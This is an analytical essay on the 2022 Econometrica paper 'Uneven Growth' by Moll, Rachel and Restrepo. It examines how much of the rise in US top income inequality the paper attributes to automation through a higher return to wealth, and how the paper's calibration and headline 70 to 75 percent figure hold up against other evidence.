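# "Uneven Growth" by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo: how much US inequality it attributes to automation, and how economists received it

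## The model and the US data fed into it

*Uneven Growth*, by Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, published in *Econometrica* in November 2022, studies how automation affects the distribution of income and wealth. Over the preceding four decades the US economy had grown by roughly 2 percent a year, but incomes in the lower half of the distribution had stagnated while those of the top 1 percent had tripled. Economists had studied at length how technology changes wages. *Uneven Growth* also examines how automation changes income from capital, which is much of the income at the very top. It concludes that automation permanently raises the return to wealth, so large fortunes grow faster. In the model, this produces about 70 to 75 percent of the rise in top income inequality since 1980, assuming automation caused the whole fall in labour's share of income.

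While the three economists worked on "Uneven Growth", Restrepo was at Boston University and Moll moved from Princeton to the London School of Economics (LSE). Rachel held posts at the Bank of England and the LSE when they circulated a version in August 2019, listed only the Bank as an affiliation in the February 2021 working paper, and had moved to University College London by publication.

The 2019 version of *Uneven Growth* modeled a single asset and people who die and leave nothing to their heirs. The 2021 version replaced death with a more general kind of loss and added a second, safe asset. The published 2022 article keeps that structure and ties more of its numbers to data. For instance, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo assumed how risky capital is in the 2021 version but inferred it from the portfolios of rich households in the published article.

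### How automation raises the return to wealth

Production in the model consists of tasks. Capital, meaning machines and software, can do some of them, and the rest need workers of a particular skill. Automation moves a task from workers to capital. "Uneven Growth" assumes that capital is cheaper than labour for every task it can do, so firms automate a task as soon as they can. It also assumes that firms spend a fixed proportion of their costs on each task. The fraction of tasks done by capital, weighted by value, therefore equals the gross capital share, which is the part of output that goes to owners of capital before depreciation. The labour share is the remainder. This means the extent of automation can be measured from the national accounts, but only if nothing else has changed the labour share.

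As tasks shift from labour to capital, firms demand more capital relative to labour. The effect on returns and wages depends on how readily households supply it. The textbook benchmark, the representative-household model, treats all households as a single saver. Whenever the return on capital exceeds this household's discount rate (the rate at which it marks down future consumption), it accumulates capital until the return falls back to that rate. Technology therefore cannot change the long-run return, and all the productivity gains eventually go to workers.

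Moll and colleagues depart from the benchmark by adding dissipation shocks. Each year, a household has a probability *p* of losing all its wealth and being left with only its labour income. Their calibration sets *p* at 4.5 percent, so this happens to a household about once every 22 years. The shock stands in for the many ways fortunes end. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in the *Online Appendix to “Uneven Growth”*, derive much the same equations from a dynasty whose current member stops caring about the heirs, from an investment that becomes obsolete, and from population growth that brings in new households without assets. Because households keep losing wealth, they must keep rebuilding it out of saving, and they will do so only if the return stays above the discount rate. The more capital firms want, the more wealth households must rebuild and the higher the return has to be, so long-run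 capital supply slopes upward.

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Call a household's assets plus the present value of its future wages its effective wealth. Between shocks, effective wealth grows at the rate (r − ρ)/σ, where r is the return, ρ the discount rate and σ a measure of how much households dislike uneven consumption over time. In a steady state, the long-run position the economy settles into, total capital K is constant, so this accumulation must exactly replace the amount pK that shocks remove. Rearranging gives

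r = ρ + pσ × (net capital share),

where the net capital share is capital's share of income after depreciation. Setting *p* to zero recovers the representative household, with r equal to ρ whatever the technology.

Suppose there is no depreciation, so the net and gross capital shares are equal. With *p* at 4.5 percent and σ at 2, pσ is 0.09. If the capital share rises from 34.5 to 42.8 percent, as it did in the US data the authors use, the return rises by 0.09 × 8.3, or about 0.75 percentage points. With depreciation of 5 percent a year, the increase is about the same, from 6.5 to 7.2 percent in the authors' own example.

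That changes who gains, though it may look small. Firms pay a rental rate for capital equal to the return plus depreciation, 11.5 percent at the start. Because capital has become more expensive, the ratio of capital to output rises by 15 percent in the paper's example, compared with 25 percent in the representative-household model. Wages suffer too, because any productivity gain must go either to workers or to the owners of capital. When capital takes 34.5 percent of output, a 10 percent increase in the rental rate absorbs almost 3.5 percent of output. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo put the whole productivity gain from automation at about 2.5 percent, so such an increase would lower the average wage. More generally, they prove that automation lowers the average wage even in the long run if *p* is above a certain threshold.

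The return also determines how unequal wealth becomes. After a shock, a household has only its future wages, and its effective wealth then grows exponentially until the next shock. Most households have another shock before they accumulate much, but a few go many decades without one. The chance of avoiding a shock shrinks exponentially with time. Exponential growth with such a random stopping time generates a Pareto distribution, which top incomes and fortunes follow fairly closely. Its tail index, the inverse of the Pareto shape parameter, is the growth rate of wealth between shocks divided by the rate at which shocks arrive, (r − ρ)/(pσ). Substituting the formula for the return shows that this index equals the net capital share.

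A higher tail index means income is more concentrated at the very top. Under the Pareto formula, an index of 0.54, roughly the US figure for 1980, implies that the top 0.1 percent receive about 35 percent of the top 1 percent's income. At 0.7, the figure for 2007, they receive half.

The economist James Meade argued in 1964, and Thomas Piketty argued again later, that inequality rises when more income goes to capital, because rich people own most of it. Moll and colleagues calculate that this effect was weak in the United States in 1980, when one extra point on the net capital share would have added only 0.07 points to the income share of the top 1 percent. Meade's figures for Britain around 1959 imply 0.41 points, because he assumed that the top 1 percent received 47 percent of all capital income. Both calculations hold the ownership of capital fixed. In the new model, ownership becomes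 more concentrated, and this accounts for most of the effect at the top.

### Why the model needs risky capital

In the simple model, the US net capital share of about 0.2 implies a tail index of about 0.2, far below anything in the data. Changing *p* or σ does not help, because both cancel out of the formula. Capital's share of net income would have to be well over half for the model to match even the 1980 figure.

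Moll, Rachel and Restrepo therefore extend the model so that only a minority of households, the investors, can own capital, and each investor's return varies randomly from year to year. Everyone else holds safe bonds, which are in effect loans to the investors. An investor who has a run of good years can get rich much faster than steady saving would allow. The extension also lets the return on capital and the interest rate on bonds diverge, as they have in the United States.

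What drives inequality here is the return to investors' wealth, the average return on an investor's whole portfolio including the effect of borrowing. It contains an adjustment for risk as well. Investors with σ above 1 save more when their returns are uncertain, and the model treats the extra saving as if the return were higher. From this the authors define

return gap = return to investors' wealth − ρ − σg,

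where g is the growth rate of the economy. The gap determines how fast successful fortunes outgrow everyone else's income. With logarithmic preferences and no discounting it reduces to Piketty's well-known “r − g”.

Let κ be the amount of capital an investor holds per dollar of wealth and ν the standard deviation of the yearly return on capital. The tail index is then

1/ζ = [D + √(D² + 2σ²κ²ν²p)] / (2pσ), with D = return gap − σκ²ν²/2.

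If ν is zero, the expression collapses to the return gap divided by pσ, which is the simple model again with growth added.

In the 1980 calibration, capital returns 6.5 percent and bonds 4.9 percent. An investor holds $1.30 of capital for every dollar of wealth and borrows the other 30 cents, so the portfolio returns about 7 percent. Adding one percentage point for the risk adjustment, then subtracting 1 for ρ and 3 for growth, leaves a return gap of 4 percent. With ν at 7.7 percent, the formula gives a tail index of 0.54. Luck contributes 0.10 of that, because the same gap without random returns would give 0.44.

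### The inputs

To apply the model to the United States, the authors divide workers into 100 groups, one for each percentile of the wage distribution, and ask how much automation hit each of them between 1980 and 2014. They assume that only routine jobs were automated, and at the same pace for every group. An occupation counts as routine if it falls in the top third on a standard measure of routine content. From the 2000 Census they compute each group's exposure, ω: the share of its wages that comes from routine jobs, relative to the same share for all workers. (Exposure measured in 1980 is very similar, with a correlation of 0.97.) The rule for group z is

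1/(1 − α_z,2014) − 1/(1 − α_z,1980) = ω_z × [1/(1 − α_2014) − 1/(1 − α_1980)],

where α is the capital share, either in the tasks of group z or in the whole economy. All groups start at 34.5 percent. A group with average exposure ends at 42.8 percent, one with half the average at about 39 percent, and one with one and a half times the average at about 46 percent. In the data exposure is greatest in the middle and lower parts of the wage distribution.

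The term in square brackets contains the entire change in the capital share over the period. The most consequential assumption in the exercise is that automation caused all of that change. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo say they are calculating what would follow if automation explained the whole decline in the labour share, and they acknowledge other causes, such as rising markups.

| Input | Value | How the authors set it |
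|---|---|---|
| Gross capital share | 34.5% in 1980, 42.8% in 2014 | Bureau of Labor Statistics series for nonfinancial corporations |
| Cost saving per automated task | 30% | Studies of industrial robots |
| Yearly risk of a dissipation shock, p | 4.5% | Gives a capital-supply elasticity of about 50 |
| Discount rate, ρ | 1% | Gives a 6.5% return to capital in 1980 |
| Capital risk, ν, and investors' share of households | 7.7% and 6.6% | Together reproduce the 1980 tail index (0.54) and portfolio exposure (κ = 1.3) |
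| σ and risk aversion | 2 and 2 | Conventional values |
| Growth and depreciation | 1.5% and 5% a year | Conventional values |
| Markups and capital taxes | None | Simplification |

Automation raises productivity only a little in the model because it saves just 30 percent of the cost of each task it takes over. Capital takes over a further 8.3 percent of tasks, which raises productivity by about 2.4 or 2.5 percent over 34 years, roughly a tenth of total US productivity growth in the period. A larger cost saving would leave more for wages.

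Moll, Rachel and Restrepo chose the values for capital risk and the number of investors so that the model would reproduce the tail index and portfolios of 1980. Its match with that year's data is therefore not evidence for the model, and only its results for later years can be. One partial outside check comes from work by Andreas Fagereng and colleagues on individual returns to wealth, which the paper cites. That work implies a comparable risk of about 6.4 percent, reasonably close to the 7.7 percent used in the model. Income and wealth have the same tail index in the model, so it cannot match the tail of income and also match the tail of wealth, which is thicker in the data.

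The discount rate, ρ, is puzzling. The article defines it as households' pure time preference plus *p*. If ρ is 1 percent and *p* is 4.5 percent, pure time preference must be minus 3.5 percent, so people would value future consumption above present consumption. In 2019 Moll and colleagues had used 3.85 percent for both ρ and *p*, which made pure time preference zero. The online appendix may explain the new value. In its variants with annuities or population growth, the pure rate replaces ρ in the formula for the return, and a pure rate of 1 percent is unremarkable. Moll and colleagues do not specify which reading they intend. The question probably matters more for interpreting the parameter than for the results, because they choose ρ to match the observed return either way.

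The results depend more on the capital-supply elasticity, the percentage by which long-run capital rises when the return goes up by one percentage point. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo assume about 50 percent and compare this with four studies of how households responded to tax changes. Converted to the same units, the estimates are all well below 50: 9 for a Dutch reform of capital taxation, 8 to 25 for the Danish wealth tax, 23 to 35 for Swiss wealth taxes, and 1 to 8 for Danish income tax reforms. If supply is that unresponsive, extra demand for capital raises the return more and the amount of capital less, so assuming 50 percent understates the rise in the return and overstates wages.

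Moll, Rachel and Restrepo call the choice conservative for this reason. That seems right for returns and wages, though capital may respond much more over several decades than it does in the studies. Where the appendix gives a duration, they follow households for between three and eight years. The case is weaker for top inequality, because a less elastic supply of capital would not necessarily make the predicted rise in the tail index any larger. In the simple model without depreciation, the tail index equals the capital share whatever the elasticity. In the extended model, a different *p* would require new values for risk and the number of investors.

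## How much of the rise in US inequality the model produces

### Wages and incomes by percentile

Moll and colleagues find that the average wage in the model hardly changes when the capital share rises from 34.5 to 42.8 percent. Real wages fall for workers below the 80th percentile of the wage distribution, with the largest drop, 10 percent, at the 25th. At the 95th percentile they rise by 7 percent. The average hardly changes because the minority of workers who gain earn so much that their gains roughly offset everyone else's losses.

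These changes are relative to a world without automation. The exercise leaves out other sources of productivity growth, which contributed about nine times as much as automation. The real wage at the 25th percentile could therefore have stayed level or even risen despite the 10 percent loss in the model.

The published article compares these predictions with actual wage changes only in a graph that plots each on its own scale, so the two match in shape but not in size. In the 2019 draft, Moll and colleagues estimated that automation of routine jobs explained 60 percent of the variation in relative wages. That is close to the result in Daron Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2021), which attributed 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure since 1980 to automation. They compared demographic groups instead of wage percentiles and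 measured automation industry by industry. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but Restrepo worked on both papers, and both measure automation using exposure to routine jobs and falling labour shares.

Moll and colleagues compare total income at each percentile before and after automation, though the people at a given percentile may not be the same. Income falls by 5 to 10 percent below the median and stays about level between the 50th and 80th percentiles. It rises by 20 percent in the lower half of the top 1 percent and by 55 percent for the top 0.1 percent. Higher returns help everyone a little, but households near the bottom own few assets and hold only bonds, whose return rises only from 4.9 to 5.2 percent.

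The income of the top 0.1 percent actually rose by 5 percent a year between 1980 and 2012, or at least 160 percent in total, much more than the model's 55 percent. But the actual increase includes general economic growth, which the model's figure excludes.

In the representative-household model, by contrast, income rises by between 10 and 18 percent at every percentile, given the same automation and the same initial distribution of wages and wealth. Wages do not stagnate. The return to wealth rises only temporarily, and while it does, everyone's effective wealth grows by the same proportion. Automation alone is therefore not enough to produce the uneven pattern, which also requires a lasting rise in the return to wealth.

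In the model, the higher wages of well-paid workers add almost nothing to incomes at the top, and at some percentiles the contribution of wages is negative. Automation raises high wages, but it also makes wages matter less for who reaches the top. A high wage gives an investor a head start, which matters less when successful fortunes grow faster. An investor with twice the wage of another is about 3.6 times as likely to reach the very top when the tail index is 0.54, but only about 2.9 times as likely when it is 0.65. More investors with ordinary wages and huge capital incomes therefore join the top group and lower its average wage.

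The model differs most from the data here, because in the data wages contributed substantially to the growth of top incomes. Moll and colleagues infer that other kinds of technical change, which they do not model, raised the highest wages.

### The tail index

The most quoted result is that automation concentrates income at the very top, raising the tail index of income from 0.54 to 0.65. The top 0.1 percent's share of the top 1 percent's income rises from about 35 to about 45 percent, compared with 50 percent in 2007.

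The formula that gave 0.54 for 1980 also reproduces the new value. Automation raises the return gap from 4 to 5.2 percent and investors' capital from $1.30 to $1.50 per dollar of wealth, and the formula becomes

1/ζ = [0.0387 + √(0.0387² + 8 × 0.0133 × 0.045)] / 0.18 ≈ 0.655,

which agrees with the published value once one allows for rounding in the inputs.

Moll and colleagues split the increase into two parts. Faster accumulation of wealth raises the index from 0.54 to 0.63, and greater exposure to risky capital accounts for the rest. This split probably understates the importance of risk-taking, because more than half of the faster accumulation also comes from investors holding more risky capital. The return on capital rises only from 6.5 to 7 percent, while the return gap widens by 1.2 percentage points. If investors kept their 1980 portfolios, the new returns on capital and bonds would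 widen the gap by a little under 0.6 points. Extra borrowing adds almost 0.4 points, because each borrowed dollar earns the difference between the return on capital and the interest on bonds. The adjustment for risk adds the remaining 0.3.

The overall result does not depend on this channel, though. In one alternative calibration, Moll and colleagues give investors very little risk aversion and a fixed borrowing limit that they always reach, so they cannot increase their exposure when capital becomes more attractive. The return on capital then rises by 0.9 points instead of 0.5, but the tail index ends up nearly the same. Two other versions start with $1.00 or $1.50 of capital per dollar of wealth. In all of them, the index rises from 0.54 to 0.65 or 0.66.

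That is good evidence that the answer does not depend on how rich households arrange their portfolios. But the variants provide no evidence about the more important assumption, how much of the fall in the labour share is due to automation, because they all leave it unchanged.

### From 0.65 to a percentage

The share of the rise in inequality that the model produces is its increase in the tail index divided by the actual increase. Moll and colleagues put this share at “about 75%” in the introduction, where they cite estimates by Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, and at “roughly 70%” in the results. With the actual 2007 value of 0.70, the share is 0.11 divided by 0.16, or 69 percent. To get 75 percent, the 2007 value would have to be just below 0.69. The introduction may use a slightly different series, or the difference may come from rounding.

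The choice of measure makes a bigger difference. The tail index is convenient in the theory, but it is not obviously the quantity that a reader has in mind when hearing about “top income inequality”. The same three values of the index imply different percentages when converted into income shares with the Pareto formula:

| Measure | 1980 | Model after automation | Actual, 2007 | Part of the rise produced |
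|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail index | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Top 0.1 percent's share of the top 1 percent's income | 35% | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Top 0.1 percent's share of all income | 4% | 9% | 13% | 56% |

The figures in the last row are based on the assumption that the formula holds for the whole distribution, which is only roughly true. They are close to the actual shares that Moll and colleagues cite, 4 percent in 1980 and 12 percent in 2007.

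The percentage that the model accounts for also depends on the end year. The share of the top 0.1 percent, including capital gains, peaked in 2007, just before the financial crisis, while the rise in the capital share is measured to 2014. If the end year for the top share were one in which it was lower, the actual increase would be smaller and the model would account for a larger percentage of it.

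None of these percentages applies to wealth inequality, for which a model with a single tail index gives no separate estimate.

The 2019 version of the model could not match the level of top inequality, and Moll and colleagues said they were not trying to judge its fit to the data. Its results already followed a pattern similar to the later ones, with incomes falling by 5 percent below the median and rising by 30 percent for the top 1 percent and 50 percent for the top 0.1 percent. Both headline percentages first appeared in the 2021 version, after Moll and colleagues added risky capital to the model. In that version they still described the exercise as exploratory and warned readers to take the comparison of steady states "with a grain of salt". They removed the warning from the published article but kept a section on the problem behind it. Rachel, summarising the paper for general readers,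 put the result at around three quarters of the rise in top income inequality.

### The model is too slow

In the model, the tail index eventually settles at 0.65, but it takes a long time to get there because the top of the distribution consists of fortunes that have grown for decades.

A rough calculation shows why. With σ equal to 2, a return gap that is 1.2 percentage points higher makes an investor's wealth grow 0.6 percentage points faster each year. If the full increase had applied from the start of 1980, a fortune that escaped every dissipation shock would on average have been about 23 percent larger by 2014 than without automation. Only about one household in five would have escaped a shock for that long. Differences of this size take several generations to compound into a much more unequal distribution.

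*The Dynamics of Inequality* (2016), by Xavier Gabaix, Jean-Michel Lasry, Pierre-Louis Lions and Moll, had already shown that standard models in which fortunes grow at random produce changes in top inequality that are far too slow to match the data. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo accept that their model belongs to this class and has the same defect. In the 2021 version, they wrote that it could not replicate the fast rise in the data.

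Top inequality can change quickly in such models if some people earn persistently higher returns than others, or if larger fortunes grow faster than small ones. The standard version includes neither feature. Studies have found persistent differences in individual returns to wealth. Changes in asset prices, which the model also leaves out, could have a similar effect. Moll and colleagues leave these extensions to future work.

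The 70 to 75 percent figure compares inequality in the model's distant future with the level the United States had already reached by 2007. In the model, automation's contribution by 2007 must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. A faster version of the model might raise that contribution to 70 to 75 percent, but it could also change the size of the long-run effect.

### How much of top income growth came from capital

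In the model, capital income accounts for nearly all of the growth in top incomes. Its role in the US data is smaller and harder to measure. Moll and colleagues use two sources for 1980 to 2012. Tax records are reliable for very high incomes, but they omit untaxed income such as pensions and retained corporate profits. The distributional national accounts, built by Piketty, Saez and Zucman, assign all national income to households, but this requires many imputations.

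In the tax records, capital income accounts for about 60 percent of the income growth of the top 0.1 percent. That figure includes the profits of S-corporations, which are taxed on the owners' personal returns instead of through the corporate income tax. Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick argued in 2019 that three quarters of these profits are a reward for the owners' own skill and work, which owners report as profit to save tax. If they are right, capital's contribution falls to about 30 percent.

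The classification matters much less in the distributional national accounts, where capital contributes around half of the top 1 percent's income growth. For the top 0.01 percent, capital contributes twice as much to income growth as labour does. The two sources differ partly because capital income is less than 10 percent of all income in the tax records but 25 to 30 percent in the accounts, in line with the national total. The tax records therefore probably understate the role of capital.

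Moll and colleagues conclude that capital produced between 30 and 70 percent of income growth at the very top, and they regard both sources as consistent with their model. That judgment seems generous at the lower end of the range, because if most of the growth came from labour income, a mechanism that works through capital can hardly have produced 70 to 75 percent of it. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, since growth in top incomes is not the same as a change in the tail index. Still, the headline result is much easier to believe if the distributional national accounts are right, even though the value of 0.70 for 2007 comes from tax records.

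### How far top incomes rose

The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter dispute the size of the increase. Like Piketty, Saez and Zucman, they start from tax returns and add the missing income until the total matches national income. According to Brookings' *Measuring income inequality*, Piketty, Saez and Zucman find that the top 1 percent's share of income after taxes and government transfers rose from 9 percent in 1960 to 15 percent in 2019, while Auten and Splinter find that it rose from 8 to 9 percent. Before taxes and transfers, Auten and Splinter do find an upward trend, but a slower one than Piketty, Saez and Zucman find, according to Equitable Growth's *New research doesn't overturn consensus on rising U.S. income inequality*.

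The disagreement is mainly about income that does not appear on tax returns. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2023), in *Comment on Auten and Splinter (2023)*, pointed out that the concentration of observed income has risen dramatically, which nobody disputes. To find a flat top share, Auten and Splinter must therefore assume that unobserved income has become much more equal, which Piketty, Saez and Zucman consider implausible. Auten and Splinter replied in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023) that other assumptions would change their top shares little.

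Neither side has changed its position since. Auten and Splinter have extended their series to 2022, and their abstract, reproduced in The Unassuming Economist's *Income Inequality in the United States*, reports that improved methods and revised data had only modest effects on top shares. They also find that after-tax inequality increased in 2022, after pandemic relief ended. In August, Piketty, Saez and Zucman's *Income Inequality in the United States* (2026) identified eight differences in method that together explain three quarters of the gap between the two teams' estimates, both of the top 1 percent's share in 2019 and of its rise since 1979. For pretax income, the most important difference is the treatment of partnership income. This narrows the dispute to specific choices of method but doesn't settle which are correct.

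If Auten and Splinter are closer to right that inequality rose less, the model produces a larger percentage of the rise. Given the same starting point in 1980, the model raises the tail index by 0.11 regardless of the actual increase. If the actual increase had been 0.08, half of what Moll and colleagues use, the model would produce almost 140 percent of it. In that case, either some other force must have held top incomes back, or automation must have caused less of the fall in the labour share than the calibration assumes.

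It is unclear how far the percentage would move, because the tail index depends on how income is divided within the top 1 percent and can't be calculated from that group's total share. Moll and colleagues also leave capital taxes out of their calibration, so pretax income is the more suitable comparison. On that measure, both teams find that top incomes rose, but they disagree about how much.

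## The capital share and the return to wealth

### Falling interest rates and rising returns

The theory depends on a rising return to wealth, but interest rates have fallen. Moll and colleagues use an estimate that the long-run real interest rate on safe US assets fell by 3 percentage points between 1960 and 2020. They attribute most of the drop to demographic change, a worldwide glut of savings and slower productivity growth.

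Moll, Rachel and Restrepo answer that the safe rate is a poor guide to what rich investors earn, because the wealth at the very top is largely in businesses and the return on business capital has risen. They measure this return as business profits after depreciation and taxes, divided by the replacement cost of the capital, plus an allowance for capital gains. They calculate it for the whole business sector, for nonfinancial corporations and for unincorporated businesses. All three series rose by about 1 to 2 percentage points between 1970 and 2020.

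Investors who borrow then gain from low interest rates. Moll and colleagues estimate that the top 1 percent hold between $1.00 and $1.50 of business capital per dollar of net worth, and about $1.30 in 1980, excluding government bonds. These figures count the debts of the firms that investors own as well as the investors' own debts. At $1.30, an extra percentage point on the return to capital adds 1.3 points to the return to wealth, and a one-point fall in the safe rate adds another 0.3. The ratio looks about right. In *Wealth Inequality in a Low Rate Environment* (2024), Matthieu Gomez and Émilien Gouin-Bonenfant found that the firms of the 100 wealthiest Americans were worth about 1.4 times the firms' equity.

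Moll and colleagues estimate that the return to investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980. The return gap, which also subtracts a growth term, has widened more, by 1.5 to 3.5 points, because trend growth slowed. In the calibrated model, the gap widens by only 1.2 points.

The data therefore seem to show more than enough, but the comparison is too favourable. The model holds growth constant, so slower growth contributes nothing to its 1.2 points, while in the data it contributes at least a point. (It should contribute even more. Trend growth fell by about 1.2 points on the authors' measure, which with σ at 2 would widen the gap by 2.4. The article does not reconcile this with its published ranges.)

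A fairer test uses the model's portfolio return without the risk adjustment, since the data series omit it too. In the calibration, that return rises from about 7.0 to 7.9 percent, and this 0.9-point increase is within the measured range of 0.5 to 2 points. But some of the measured increase comes from cheaper borrowing, whereas the safe rate in the model rises slightly. The evidence is consistent with automation having an effect of roughly the size the model predicts, but it does not show that automation caused the measured increase.

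The estimates are also sensitive to method. In the 2021 version, Moll and colleagues valued households' shares and businesses at market prices and estimated that the gap widened by 0.7 to 2 points between 1980 and 2007. They also found a large but temporary drop in the gap during the Great Recession.

Both versions exclude housing and fix expected capital gains at their long-run average, so a trend in capital gains cannot show up in the results. Neither accounts for changes in the discount rate, which Moll and colleagues consider conservative because they think the rate has fallen.

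A more serious concern is that profit divided by replacement cost measures what someone earns by building up a business, which differs from what people earn by buying shares at market prices. The evidence on share buyers' returns is less encouraging. In the online appendix, Moll and colleagues report that dividend yields have declined since the 1980s, although they are about where they were in the 1960s. Daniel Greenwald, Matteo Leombroni, Hanno Lustig and colleagues, in *Financial and Total Wealth Inequality with Declining Interest Rates*, found that expected real returns fell on stocks and housing as well as on bonds. Gomez and Gouin-Bonenfant treat the return on US capital as constant, and estimate that the return investors require on debt and equity fell by about 2 percentage points between 1985 and 2015.

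These findings are compatible if share prices rose relative to the capital behind them. Existing owners would have made large gains, while new buyers could expect lower returns. The case for a rising return is then much stronger for founders and owners of private businesses than for heirs with diversified portfolios.

### Why capital did not grow more

In the model, automation raises capital per unit of output by only 15 percent, because capital also becomes more expensive. The capital share, which equals the rental rate multiplied by the ratio of capital to output, rises by about a quarter. If the rental rate stayed the same, the ratio would therefore rise by about 25 percent. But Moll and colleagues assume that the rental rate rises from 11.5 to 12.5 percent, so the ratio rises by a factor of 1.25 divided by 12.5/11.5, or 1.15.

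That calculation uses a larger increase in the return on capital than either version of the model produces. The return rises by 0.7 points in the simple model and 0.5 in the extended one. With those increases and a final capital share of 42.8 percent, the same formula gives 17 and 19 percent, respectively. The argument still holds, but it explains less of the missing capital than the article suggests.

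In the appendix, Moll and colleagues compare the prediction with US data. The ratio of capital to GDP has “increased somewhat” since the 1970s, and the increase is larger when capital is measured by the services it provides than by the value of the stock. Business investment has also risen somewhat relative to GDP, and faster in quantity than in value because capital goods became cheaper. They consider the model's 15 percent well within the observed range. That may be true, but the comparison is so loose that it can hardly distinguish 15 percent from 25 percent.

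### The capital share and top incomes

Meade and Piketty's older argument, which does not depend on a change in returns, explains little of the rise in top income shares. A one-point rise in the capital share adds only 0.07 points to the top 1 percent's income share, because in 1980 that group received 15.3 percent of capital income and 8.3 percent of labour income, a difference of 7 points.

The net capital share has risen by 6 to 8 points since the 1970s. If each point adds 0.07 points to the top share, a rise of 6 points adds 0.42. The top share rose by far more, from 10 percent in 1980 to 20 percent in 2012. Meade's much larger figure for Britain, 0.41 per point, would still add only about 2.5 points.

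Data from other countries offer some support for a stronger link. Moll and colleagues re-estimated a relationship that Erik Bengtsson and Daniel Waldenström had studied in 15 countries, with data going back to 1891. In the simple model, if wages are equal, the income share of the top fraction *q* is *q* raised to the power of one minus the net capital share, so one extra percentage point of capital share should raise that income share by −ln(*q*) percent.

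| Group | Estimated rise in income share per extra point of net capital share | Rise implied by the simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1 percent | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| Top 1 percent | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| Top 10 percent | 1.6% | 2.3% |

The fit is surprisingly good for such a simple formula, and the calibration did not use these data. But it is only a correlation, and wars or taxes could have moved both variables. It also doesn't rule out the older argument. For a group with 10 percent of all income, a 3.9 percent increase is 0.39 percentage points, about what Meade's figures imply from composition alone.

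The British industrial revolution fits the pattern too. Between 1760 and 1840, the share of income going to capital other than land rose from 20 to 40 percent and the profit rate rose from 10 to 20 percent, while average wages stagnated.

### Causes other than automation

The calculation for the United States attributes the whole fall in the labour share to automation. In the model, however, top inequality depends on the after-tax share of income going to capital, including profits:

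(1 − τ) × [1 − (1 − α)/ϕ],

where τ is the tax rate on capital income, α the share of tasks done by capital and ϕ the markup. Any force that raises this quantity by the same amount has the same effect on returns and on the tail index. Moll and colleagues state this clearly. It means that the rise in the index from 0.54 to 0.65 is really the effect of a higher capital share, whatever caused it.

If firms had priced at cost in 1980 and later charged about 15 percent more than cost, the labour share would have fallen from 65.5 to 57.2 percent without any automation. The ratio of capital to output would be the same whether markups or automation had caused the fall, because in the appendix's equations it depends only on the after-tax capital share and the return, which would be the same in both cases.

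Higher markups would not raise productivity, as automation does, and they would lower all wages in the same proportion, whereas automation lowers them most for people in routine jobs. The case for automation as the explanation therefore rests on how wages changed across the distribution, and the growth of top incomes does not strengthen it.

Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in 2020 that the average US markup rose from 21 percent above marginal cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. Applied directly to the model, this increase would cut the labour share by a quarter, about twice the actual fall. Either some of the increase paid for overheads instead of profits, or something else pushed the labour share up at the same time. David Autor and colleagues, also in 2020, emphasised the shift of sales towards "superstar" firms with low labour shares. That shift could reflect market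 power, but such firms may also be more automated. Markups probably explain some of the fall in the labour share, but it is hard to say how much.

Lower taxes on capital raise the after-tax return without reducing the labour share, so they would add to the effect of automation.

Rents and house prices did not produce the 8.3-point rise in the capital share that Moll and colleagues use in their calibration, because their series covers only nonfinancial corporations. Housing is a concern because Matthew Rognlie showed in 2015 that it accounts for the whole long-run increase in the net capital share of large rich economies since 1948. Outside housing, the share fell until the 1970s and then recovered. But Moll and colleagues apply the 8.3-point rise to the whole economy, and nonfinancial corporations account for only about half of US GDP, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity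 and Costs* (2026). Broader measures in the appendix rose by 6 to 8 points, which suggests that this exaggerates the shock, though probably not by much.

Maya Eden and Paul Gaggl directly estimated that automation caused about half of the decline in the US labour share, based on the growing share of income that goes to information and communication technology. If the tail index rises roughly in proportion to the shock, half the shock would raise it by about 0.055 instead of 0.11. The actual increase was 0.16, so automation would account for about a third of the rise in top income inequality instead of 70 percent. If markups caused the other half of the decline, the model would still produce the full 70 percent, but half of that would be due to markups.

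### The labour share since the calibration

The calibration stops in 2014. Labour's share has since reached 52.8 percent, in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). That figure covers all businesses outside farming, so it is not comparable with the 57.2 percent in the calibration, which covers only nonfinancial corporations.

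Much of the decline is recent, according to the Bureau's indexes. By mid-2026, labour costs per unit of output in the business sector were 24.1 percent higher than in 2017, and prices were 32.5 percent higher. The ratio of the two implies that the labour share was about 6 percent, or roughly three and a half percentage points, below its 2017 level. Around half of that fall came in the final year, when prices rose 4.7 percent and unit labour costs only 1.4 percent. Such a sudden change looks more like higher profit margins than a gradual transfer of tasks to machines.

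By a broader measure, workers' share of income also fell. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year 2026 could be the only one since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. If the decline lasts, the model implies still more concentration at the top, whether automation or markups caused the decline.

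### Rival accounts of wealth concentration

Other economists explain the concentration of wealth without giving automation a central role. In *Sources of U.S. Wealth Inequality* (2021), Joachim Hubmer, Per Krusell and Anthony Smith cite one set of estimates in which the top 1 percent's share of US wealth rose from about 25 percent in 1980 to over 40 percent, and the top 0.1 percent's share from under 10 to over 20 percent.

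Hubmer, Krusell and Smith fed historical changes in taxes, earnings and asset returns into a model of household saving. They concluded that the most important cause of rising wealth inequality was the sharp drop in tax progressivity from the late 1970s, which let rich households keep more of their returns. Changes in asset returns mattered mainly for the timing. Higher earnings inequality and the declining labour share fell far short of explaining the data. These findings directly challenge "Uneven Growth", though they concern wealth and not income. They also suggest that taxes were an important omission from its calibration.

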